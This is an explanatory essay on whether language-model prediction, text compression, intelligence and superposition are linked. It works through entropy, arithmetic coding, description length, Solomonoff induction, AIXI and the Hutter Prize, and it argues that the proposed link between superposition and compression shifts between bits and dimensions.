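# Compression, Intelligence and Superposition in Language Models

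## Bits, features and the argument in outline

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers use the word "compression" about them in two ways. In information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, a program that predicts text well can also shrink a text file to a fraction of its size, and some researchers hold that shrinking data well is intelligence, or at least produces it. In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, neural networks appear to represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition and often describe it as compression too. One could combine the two ideas and conclude that superposition is how language models achieve the compression that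 makes them capable, but whether this follows depends on what exactly a model compresses and on the unit used to measure it.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, extended the unit to events of any probability. Under an ideal code, an event with probability *p* has a **code length** of −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and takes 1 bit, while an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. More likely events get shorter codes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, whereas their code lengths add. Two heads in a row, for example, have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and take 1 + 1 = 2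 bits.

Now take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and tails takes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. Over many flips the average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per flip.

This average is the **entropy** of the coin. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits per flip on average if the receiver must be able to restore the flips exactly.

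Nobody can send half a binary digit, but a sender can average about half a digit per flip by encoding flips in groups. For pairs, one can send 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. Two heads come up 81 percent of the time, and the average is 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per flip. Longer groups bring the average closer to 0.47, and arithmetic coding nearly reaches it by treating the whole message as one group.

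This assumes that whoever designs the code knows the coin's probabilities. Someone who thought the bent coin was fair would use 1 bit for every flip. Someone who had the probabilities backwards, and expected tails nine times in ten, would use about 3 bits per flip on average, more than six times the entropy. The average code length therefore measures how good the designer's probabilities are, which is why compression is connected to prediction.

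### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a". Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 here and "cat" 1/8. If the next token is "dog", encoding it takes 1 bit, and if it is "cat", 3 bits. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 15.6 bits for every token in any text.

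The model computes these probabilities with its **parameters**. Most of them are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. The rest are biases, which shift the threshold at which a unit responds. Training adjusts the parameters, over a very large body of text, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) allows two bytes per parameter. At that rate, the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes.

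A network computes in **layers**, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list a layer outputs for one input is its **activation vector**, and the length of that list is the layer's **width**, written *m*. Researchers often call the entries neurons. Unlike the parameters, the activation vector changes with every token the model reads. The parameter count is also much larger than the width. Fully connecting two layers of width 4,096 takes 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million.

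A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which prompted most of the later work, that they are not confident in any single definition. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, with a value that measures how strongly the feature is present. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

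In a layer of width 2, for example, the direction for "in French" could be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "mentions a dog" could be (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first. If the first feature has the value 2 and the second the value 1, the activation vector is (0.4, 2.2). Multiplying this vector by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives the feature's value: 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2 for French, and 0.4 × (−0.8) + 2.2 × 0.6 = 1 for the dog. Both readings are exact, although each of the two neurons responds to both features. But a space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with some of the others, which causes errors in the readings.

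Features of this kind can affect what a model writes, as well as correlate with the subject of the text. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in images. When the researchers held the direction's value at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it generated the reply that it was the bridge.

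**Sparsity** means that only a few features are active on any one input. A passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely involves quantum physics. If a network represents *d* = 100,000 features, and each is active on one input in a thousand, then about *k* = 100 of them are active at a time. Sparsity matters because two features with overlapping directions interfere with each other's readings only when at least one of them is active.

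### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument that joins compression, intelligence and superposition runs as follows.

1. Predicting text is compressing it.
2. Compressing well amounts to intelligence, or produces it.
3. A model of limited size must compress what it represents.
4. Neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, through superposition.
5. So superposition is the mechanism of the compression in premise 2.

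Premise 2 is the *compression hypothesis*. The last line, which is really the conclusion, is the *proposed link*.

Premise 1 has the firmest support. Delétang and colleagues point out that training minimises the expected number of bits the text would take up if the model were used as a compressor. Two papers that use compression to evaluate language models, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), start from the same equivalence and trace it to Shannon. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that any efficient predictor yields a compressor whose average output is at most 2 bits per text further from the optimum than the predictor is. The reverse conversion, from compressor to predictor, is more limited. It works for compressors that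 keep their inputs in order, but it fails for some others if some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, as cryptographers widely believe.

The compression hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. Both appear in material from the Hutter Prize, a contest with a nominal fund of 500,000 euros that awards money for improvements in compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia; the record is about 110 megabytes. The announcement, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, claims only that compressing well is "closely related to intelligence". The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, goes further and treats compression ratios as measures of intelligence. In a talk that The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Ilya Sutskever instead used compression to explain why a system can learn useful things from unlabelled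 data. On this view compression produces ability, but the two need not be the same thing.

The "must compress" in premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because a network can also leave features out. The usual support for the premise is an appeal to scale. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a layer with a limited number of neurons uses superposition to accommodate features for countless people, places, kinds and qualities. *The Physics of Representations*, a chapter in Princeton University's course notes on the theory of deep learning, likewise takes limited width as the basic constraint and superposition as how the network works within it. However, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were active all the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. It stored more than two only when the features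 were sparse. The premise therefore needs sparsity as well as limited width.

On premise 4, nobody seriously disputes that superposition can happen. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the toy networks as showing that it definitely occurs in at least some situations. But Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks, and Beckmann and Queloz, who rely heavily on superposition, note that later research may yet disprove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, requires more than a count of features. It defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each one to within a stated error.

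Each of the first four premises has its defenders, but no paper appears to defend the whole chain. The nearest thing is a remark by Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He was discussing why larger models learn more from the same data. His answer, which he called naive, was that a model is too small to predict the whole internet accurately, so it has to compress a great deal and tolerate noise, and superposition is the "compression strategy" it learns. This connects prediction and limited size to superposition but leaves out the compression hypothesis. Earlier in the conversation Bricken had described most intelligence as pattern matching, which is a different idea. He also spoke of packing in more features than the model has *parameters*, while Elhage and colleagues compare features with *dimensions*. His claim is much larger, because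 a model has far more parameters than dimensions.

Beckmann and Queloz hold that superposition gives a model the dense stock of features on which conceptual understanding depends. They report separately that some networks become simpler, needing a shorter description, when they stop memorising and begin to generalise. They do not say that superposition reduces the number of bits needed to describe anything.

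### One word, several meanings

That omission points to the weak spot in the argument. The compression hypothesis, at least in the form the Hutter Prize tests, is about compressing text into fewer bits without loss, so that every character can be recovered. Premise 4 is about representing the values of features inside a layer with fewer dimensions. This compression is lossy, so the values can only be recovered with errors. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as encoding features beyond the point at which they stay free of interference. Its measure is based on Shannon's entropy but gives a number of neurons, the minimum needed to carry the observed features without loss.

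Each dimension of an activation vector holds a number, and how many bits that number takes depends on how precisely it is stored, so a network could use fewer dimensions without saving any bits. The compressed file also doesn't contain the activation vector. When two people use a language model to send a text, both have a copy of the model, and the sender transmits only the code for the tokens. Premise 3 makes it easy to overlook the shift from bits to dimensions, because "limited size" can mean few parameters or a narrow layer, and "what it represents" can mean the training text or the features of a single input.

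An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway is invalid as it stands, but its conclusion may still be true. If packing more features into a layer helps a network give the right next token a higher probability, then lossy packing inside the network would shorten the lossless code for the text, and this measurable effect would connect premises 2 and 4. The idea is plausible. Shi and colleagues list neural scaling laws, the regular fall in prediction error as models grow, among the phenomena that researchers have tried to explain by superposition.

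## Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

Compressing text with a language model requires a way to turn the model's probabilities into binary digits. The standard method is **arithmetic coding**, which *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) traces to papers by Pasco and Rissanen in 1976. Its output is almost as short as the model's probabilities allow, so the length of the compressed text depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

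### Arithmetic coding

The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it one symbol at a time. At each step, the sender divides the current interval into one piece for each possible next symbol, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities for those symbols. The sender keeps the piece for the actual next symbol, and that piece becomes the interval to divide in the next step.

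Suppose the only symbols are a, b and c, and the message is "abc".

| Next symbol | Model's probabilities for a, b, c | Interval the sender keeps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 1/16 to 7/16 | 3/8 |
| c | 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 | 25/64 to 28/64 | 3/64 |

The piece for b starts an eighth of the way into the interval from 0 to 1/2, at 1/16. It takes up three quarters of that interval, so it is 3/8 wide and ends at 7/16. After c, the final width is 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64, which is the probability the model gave to the whole message. The code length is −log₂(3/64), or about 4.4 bits: 1 bit for a, 0.4 for b and 3 for c.

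The sender now needs binary digits that specify a range inside the final interval. The range starts as 0 to 1, and each digit halves it, with 0 keeping the lower half and 1 the upper. Four digits narrow it to a width of 4/64, which is too wide to fit inside 3/64. Five digits narrow it to 2/64, and 01101 gives the range from 26/64 to 28/64, which fits, so the message takes 5 bits.

The receiver has the same model and repeats the steps. The digits 01101 stand for 26/64, which lies between 0 and 1/2, so the first symbol is a. The receiver gives this a to the model and gets the same probabilities for the second symbol as the sender did. 26/64 lies in the piece for b, and after that in the piece for c. A marker for the end of the text, with its own probability, tells the receiver when to stop. The sender's and receiver's probabilities have to match exactly, because a tiny discrepancy could put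 the receiver in the wrong piece and garble everything that follows.

The rounding from 4.4 bits to 5 happens once per message, however long the message is. Delétang and colleagues show that the encoded length is at most −log₂ of the message's probability, rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Storing the ends of the intervals with 32-bit precision adds a negligible number of bits. A code with a separate codeword for each symbol has to round up for every symbol. For a thousand tokens that each had a probability of 3/4, it would need 1,000 bits, while arithmetic coding would need at most 417.

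### Code length is cross-entropy

The same sum gives the code length of a text of any length. For tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is

−log₂ *p*(*x*₁) − log₂ *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − log₂ *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, this is the model's cross-entropy on the text. Divided by the number of tokens, it is the **cross-entropy loss**, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text. Most training software uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. A loss of 2 in natural units is about 2.9 bits per token.

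Better prediction can remove only part of this cost. Let *p* be the true probability of a text and *q* the probability the model gives it. Then −log₂ *q* = −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p*/*q*), and averaging over texts gives

cross-entropy = entropy + average of log₂(*p*/*q*).

The last term is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, the number of bits wasted because the model's probabilities are wrong. It is zero when the probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits per flip if the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, and about 2.5 bits if the model gives heads a probability of 0.1.

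Nobody knows the true probabilities of text, and *Information Capacity* (2025) notes that a model can only approximate them. So we can't tell how much of a loss of 2.5 bits per token comes from the model's mistakes and how much from the text being unpredictable. But the part due to unpredictability is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model. If two models share a tokenizer and one has a loss 0.1 bits lower on the same kind of text, its mistakes add 0.1 fewer bits per token.

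Losses per token can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, because one model's tokens may be longer than another's. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that ranks language models by how well they compress text, therefore divides the code length by the size of the original file. A compression rate of 10 percent means the code is a tenth the size of the file, or 0.8 bits per 8-bit byte. The test leaves out the rounding, as well as the space needed to store the model, which can matter far more.

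All of this describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train chatbots further to give helpful answers. The model still assigns probabilities, so people can still use it to compress text, but developers are no longer training it to produce the shortest code.

### Language models against standard compressors

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested two language models, Llama 2 and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, as compressors. Newer models have overtaken both, but the results still show what happens when the model's size counts as part of the compressed data. The researchers used three one-gigabyte datasets, which contained text from Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Because the models could only read text, the researchers turned each pixel or sound sample into a text character and separately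 stored the one bit lost in each conversion. They compared the models with two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, the usual lossless formats for images and audio.

The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
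| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

For Chinchilla, the paper's abstract reports 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. These figures are lower than those in its table of results, but the model beats the standard compressors on either set. It does so even though the language models had to work on pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the standard compressors in this table could use the whole file. When gzip was limited to pieces of that size, it compressed text to only 48.1 percent of its original size.

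Chinchilla had Wikipedia in its training data, so it may have partly memorised the text, but memorisation is a much less likely explanation for its results on the images and the speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute those results to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of a piece of data from the part it has already read, without any change to its parameters. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, made the images and the speech more than twice as large. One limitation is that the researchers had access to the large models' probabilities for only the hundred most likely next tokens. Any other token would get no piece of the interval, so a real compressor would need another way to encode it.

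Later work suggests that the result for speech does not extend to audio in general. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) found that FLAC compresses nearly all recordings better than text-trained models do, including music and bird recordings. The models did better on only two sets of recordings, both reduced to 8 bits per sample, the precision Delétang and colleagues had used. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), much smaller networks trained directly on audio compressed unfamiliar recordings to 49 percent of their original size, compared with 54 percent for FLAC, even when the networks' parameters were counted in the compressed size. But networks generally did poorly on kinds of data they had not trained on.

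The last column of the table includes the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it with the compressed text means sending 140 times as much data as the original. The small network takes up only 6.4 megabytes and beats gzip and LZMA2 on text even when its size is included. Delétang and colleagues found that every amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more data than they save through better compression. If Chinchilla kept compressing similar text to 8.3 percent of its original size, it would overtake gzip at about 600 gigabytes of text and LZMA2 at about 950.

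Even a small language model can be larger than the file it compresses. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a 135-million-parameter model with several simpler predictors and compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7 megabytes, but the model's weights take up about 500 megabytes.

### Two ways to count the model

Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. Two people who both already have Chinchilla can ignore it. But a measure of how much a model has learned about its training data has to include the model's size, because otherwise a model that had memorised the data would seem to compress it to almost nothing. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) discusses an extreme case, in which image classifiers memorise randomly assigned labels and reach 100 percent accuracy on them. Random labels are incompressible. By the paper's counting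 argument, any given code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on 50,000 such labels.

Under the **minimum description length principle**, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest **description length**, which is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. A more complicated model is better only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data.

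A **two-part code** follows the principle literally, because the sender transmits the parameters first and then the data encoded with them. Suppose a bent coin comes up heads in 900 of 1,000 flips. The sender could choose the probability of heads from 32 evenly spaced values, which takes 5 bits, and send the nearest, about 0.89. The flips then take just under 470 bits, for a total of about 475, compared with 1,000 bits if the receiver assumed a fair coin. Choosing from 1,024 values instead would take 10 bits and save less than 1 bit on the flips. For simple models and data that fit them, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) states that learning adds roughly half of log₂ *N* bits per parameter to the message, where *N* is the number of observations. For 1,000 flips, that is about 5 bits.

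An online or **prequential code** lets a sender transmit data without sending the model's parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and agree on how to train it. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the untrained model. Both sides train on that piece, then the sender encodes the next piece with the improved model, and so on. The two copies of the model stay identical because the receiver has decoded everything the sender trains on.

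For the coin, the sender and receiver could agree to estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The first flip takes 1 bit, because the estimate is 1/2. If it comes up heads, the estimate rises to 2/3 and a second head takes 0.58 bits. After all 1,000 flips the total is about 474 bits, whatever order the heads and tails came in. The receiver ends up with a good estimate of the coin's probability without being sent it, and the poor early estimates add about as many bits as the 5 in the two-part code.

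For neural networks, the two codes give very different results. Blier and Ollivier measured the bits needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, to someone who already had the photographs. Without any learning, this takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code with 32 bits per weight took more than 428 million, and it still took more than 14 million with the methods then available for shrinking networks. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, 27 percent of the number needed without learning, and the network it produced classified 93 percent of new photographs correctly. One likely reason for the difference is that many settings of the weights work about equally well, and only the two-part code uses bits to specify one of them exactly.

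The prequential code also has drawbacks. A large network predicts badly at first, and one of Blier and Ollivier's networks needed 5,000 photographs before its cumulative code length fell below the length without learning. The receiver also has to repeat the whole training, so Delétang and colleagues used the two-part code.

The prequential code also gives an estimate of how many bits the model itself accounts for. It is the total code length minus the code length of the same data under the final, fully trained model. Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret. For the coin it is 474 − 469, or about 5 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the loss curve, which plots the loss on each new example during training, and the curve's final level. Blier and Ollivier had already interpreted the difference as the information the parameters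 contain about the data, but this was an intuition, since the code encodes the labels, not the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the regret is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, so it is an upper limit on what the network has learned.

A language model's training run is already close to a prequential code. If every token appears only once, the loss on each batch of text, measured before the model learns from it, is the number of bits needed to send that batch. If a model with 7 billion parameters is trained on 2 trillion tokens and its loss averages 3 bits per token over the run, the code for the training text takes up 750 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, the text itself takes up 8 terabytes, so the compression rate is about 9 percent, including the extra bits used while the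 model was still learning. A two-part code would add only 14 gigabytes for the weights. The enormous percentages in the table therefore come from testing large models on a single gigabyte, and don't show that such models fail to compress the text they learn from.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a compressor. Turning a compressor into a language model is harder, and Mazor and colleagues work out when it is possible. Their theorem concerns *monotone* compressors, in which if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its codeword also comes before the other's. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out the pieces of each interval in order. In the example above, every message that starts with a gets a number below 1/2, and every message that starts with b or c gets a higher one.

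Turning a predictor into a compressor adds at most 2 bits per text, which is negligible for a 1,000-token text that takes 3,000 bits. A monotone compressor whose average code length is within δ bits of the entropy can be turned into a predictor whose cross-entropy is also within δ bits of the entropy. Both conversions run in time polynomial in the length of the text.

Running a compressor's decoder on random bits turns it into a predictor. If the codeword for some text is 5 bits long, random bits begin with it one time in 32. The decoder therefore produces each text with a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus its code length, so the cross-entropy can't exceed the average code length. This generates whole texts, but a predictor needs the probability of the next token. Texts that begin with "the cat" are neighbours in dictionary order, and if the code preserves that order, the bit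 strings that decode to them are neighbours too. A binary search finds the first and last of these strings, and the distance between them gives the probability that a text begins with "the cat". Dividing it by the probability that a text begins with "the" gives the probability of "cat" after "the". If the code didn't preserve the order, the strings could be scattered anywhere, and there would be far too many to count.

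Without that condition, the conversion can fail if **one-way functions** exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. They make it possible to stretch a short string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. Suppose *x* is a string of *n* random bits, *g*(*x*) is the stretched version with 2*n* bits, and each text consists of *g*(*x*) followed by *x*. A compressor can send only *x*, because the receiver can calculate *g*(*x*) from it. This takes *n* bits, which equals the entropy, so no compressor could do better.

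A predictor has to read the same text from left to right. It reads *g*(*x*) first, which looks like 2*n* random bits to any efficient predictor, so it needs about 1 bit to encode each of them. Mazor and colleagues prove that for long strings every efficient predictor uses at least nearly *n* bits more than necessary, which makes its total at least about twice the optimum. If *x* came first, the predictor would need *n* bits for *x* and could then calculate the rest. The compressor does better only because it can read the whole text before it sends anything.

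If one-way functions don't exist, even in a weaker form, every efficient compressor yields a predictor that is about as good. But their absence would break most of modern cryptography, so few people expect it.

The counterexample is artificial, and it is unclear how much the problem matters for ordinary compressors. Delétang and colleagues tried a simpler way of turning gzip into a predictor. They added each possible next byte to the text and measured how much longer the compressed file got. A byte that adds 3 bits gets a weight of 1/8. The text they generated this way was gibberish, while Chinchilla's was fluent English. Mazor and colleagues suggest that the missing order helps explain such failures. However, gzip also compresses text far less well than Chinchilla, so we would expect it to predict badly anyway. The simpler method also adds an error at every step. If the next symbol is 0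 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, but code lengths have to be whole numbers of bits, the best the method can do is give each a probability of 1/2. This wastes about 0.03 bits per symbol, so the total waste grows with the length of the text.

Premise 1 of the argument, that predicting text is compressing it, needs only the conversion from predictor to compressor, so it holds for every language model to within 2 bits per text if the model's size is excluded or counted separately. The converse, that anything that compresses text well can also predict it, does not hold for all compressors. Showing that a network contains a very compact encoding of a text would therefore not show that the network can efficiently predict the text's next token.

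## The argument that compressing well amounts to intelligence

The compression hypothesis, premise 2 of the argument, is older than language models. Its mathematics goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently began to measure the information in a string by the length of the computer programs that produce it.

### The shortest program

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A million digits of π take up 415 kilobytes at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per digit. But a program of a few hundred bytes can compute them, so their complexity is low. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no such short description, and neither do most strings. As the Hutter Prize FAQ explains, each compressed file can decompress to only one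 original, and there are far fewer short files than long ones. No compressor can therefore shorten more than 0.4 percent of all files of a given length by one byte or more.

Entropy describes a source of strings, such as a coin, whereas Kolmogorov complexity describes a single string. This complexity depends on the programming language. But as Matt Mahoney explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), a program written in one language also runs in another if we add a compiler, so changing the language increases the complexity by at most the length of the compiler.

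No program can compute *K* for every string, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits, and output it. If that longer program is shorter than 10,000 bits, the string's complexity is also below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If it isn't, the same argument works with a bigger number, because writing a bigger number into the program takes only a few more bits. People can find shorter descriptions of a file, but in general they can't tell when they have reached the shortest.

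### Predicting with every program at once

**Solomonoff induction** predicts the next symbol in a sequence using every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, which is the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The probability of a symbol coming next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting it. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and keeps alternating, so it predicts a 0. The other is 14 bits long and predicts a 1. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94 percent.

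The method comes with a guarantee. Let *μ* be the process that really generates the data, *K*(*μ*) the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and *M*(*x*) the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the data *x*. Because the weighted sum includes *μ*, *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) times *μ*(*x*), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *μ*(*x*) + *K*(*μ*) + a constant.

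So someone who knows nothing about the process needs at most about *K*(*μ*) more bits than someone who knew it from the start, however long the data. Solomonoff proved a related bound on prediction error in 1978. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next bit add up to an expected total of at most about 0.35 × *K*(*μ*). For a process with a 1,000-bit description, this bound is 347, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is below 35,000, even in an infinite sequence.

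Solomonoff induction provides the best theoretical argument for linking compression with learning. It applies to any process a computer could simulate, and it measures how hard a process is to learn by the length of its description. However, it isn't computable either, and it covers only prediction.

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter, who founded the Hutter Prize, added actions and rewards in **AIXI**, a theoretical agent he introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, weights each by 2^(−length), and works out which plan has the highest expected total reward. It takes the first action of that plan and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

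Mahoney simplifies Hutter's result by summing it up as a proof that the best strategy is to assume the shortest program consistent with past observations. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once. Under a 20-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. Under a 23-bit program that fits the past equally well, the left button gives nothing and the right gives 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reward is 8/9 for the left button and 10/9 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, while an agent that used only the shortest program would press the left.

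Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter turned this framework into a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent *π*, the formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 128 times as much as one with a 17-bit description. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

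In this formula, Kolmogorov complexity only sets how much each environment counts, and the agent earns its score through rewards. A perfect compressor that never acts would score no better than any other inactive agent, and the measure doesn't require a good agent to compress anything in a recognisable way. Hutter's FAQ lists compression as one of two key ingredients of intelligence, along with the maximisation of utility.

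Good prediction doesn't guarantee good action either. In Solomonoff induction, an awkward choice of programming language leads to only a limited number of errors, because new data correct them. An agent that acts may never collect the data it needs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that one can choose the language so that AIXI gives a high probability to disaster if it ever departs from some fixed behaviour. AIXI then never departs from that behaviour, so it never collects the data that would show the prediction of disaster was wrong.

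### Text compression as a test

Mahoney, who developed a family of compressors called PAQ, wanted a test that people could run. The best-known test of machine intelligence at the time was Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argued that a perfect model of text would pass this test. Such a model assigns a probability to every string, so the probability of an answer *a* after a question *q* is *P*(*qa*)/*P*(*q*). A machine that draws its answers from these probabilities gives each answer as often as people do.

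Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that optimal compression is harder than passing Turing's test. If 70 percent of people say "red" when asked the colour of roses, a machine that always says "red" is convincing. But it is useless as a compressor, because it gives all other answers a probability of zero and so has no code for them.

In the same paper, he scrambled a novel by Thomas Hardy by swapping letters within words, then whole words, then phrases. The swaps were reversible and left the file size unchanged, but they made the text harder to compress. He concluded from the results that better compressors make greater use of grammar and meaning. Even the best program needed 1.94 bits per character for the original novel. Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character.

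One objection is that people are intelligent but can't compress text. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". Turning those probabilities into a code is easier, but the decompressor has to reproduce them exactly. A computer can do this by repeating its calculation, but a person can't because a person's estimates change from day to day.

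The larger difficulty is that the argument is about a perfect model, and no real model is perfect. Suppose a gigabyte of text contains a hard question and its answer every 100,000 characters, and that predicting an answer correctly saves 10 bits. Predicting all 10,000 answers would save 12.5 kilobytes, about 0.01% of the size of the Hutter Prize record. A compressor could therefore come very close to the optimum and still get every one of these answers wrong.

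The Hutter Prize turned Mahoney's idea into a contest. Entrants submit a compressor and an archive that reproduces the gigabyte of Wikipedia without any other input, and the score is the total size of the two. Each program must finish in about 50 hours on the test machines, with at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. An entry that beats the record by at least 1 percent wins the same percentage of the 500,000 euros. The prize had paid out 29,945 euros by September 2024, when a new record brought the total size to 5 percent below the 2019 starting point.

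Hutter requires lossless compression, although people mostly remember the gist of what they read. He argues in his FAQ that apparent noise can carry information. For instance, typing z for y suggests a particular national keyboard, which may correlate with the subject of the article. Mahoney adds that encoding the exact wording takes few extra bits, since choosing among a thousand ways to phrase a sentence takes only about 10. Hutter also claims that lossless compression implies AI but lossy compression doesn't. If so, the lossy packing of features inside a network would count toward intelligence only if it shortened the lossless code.

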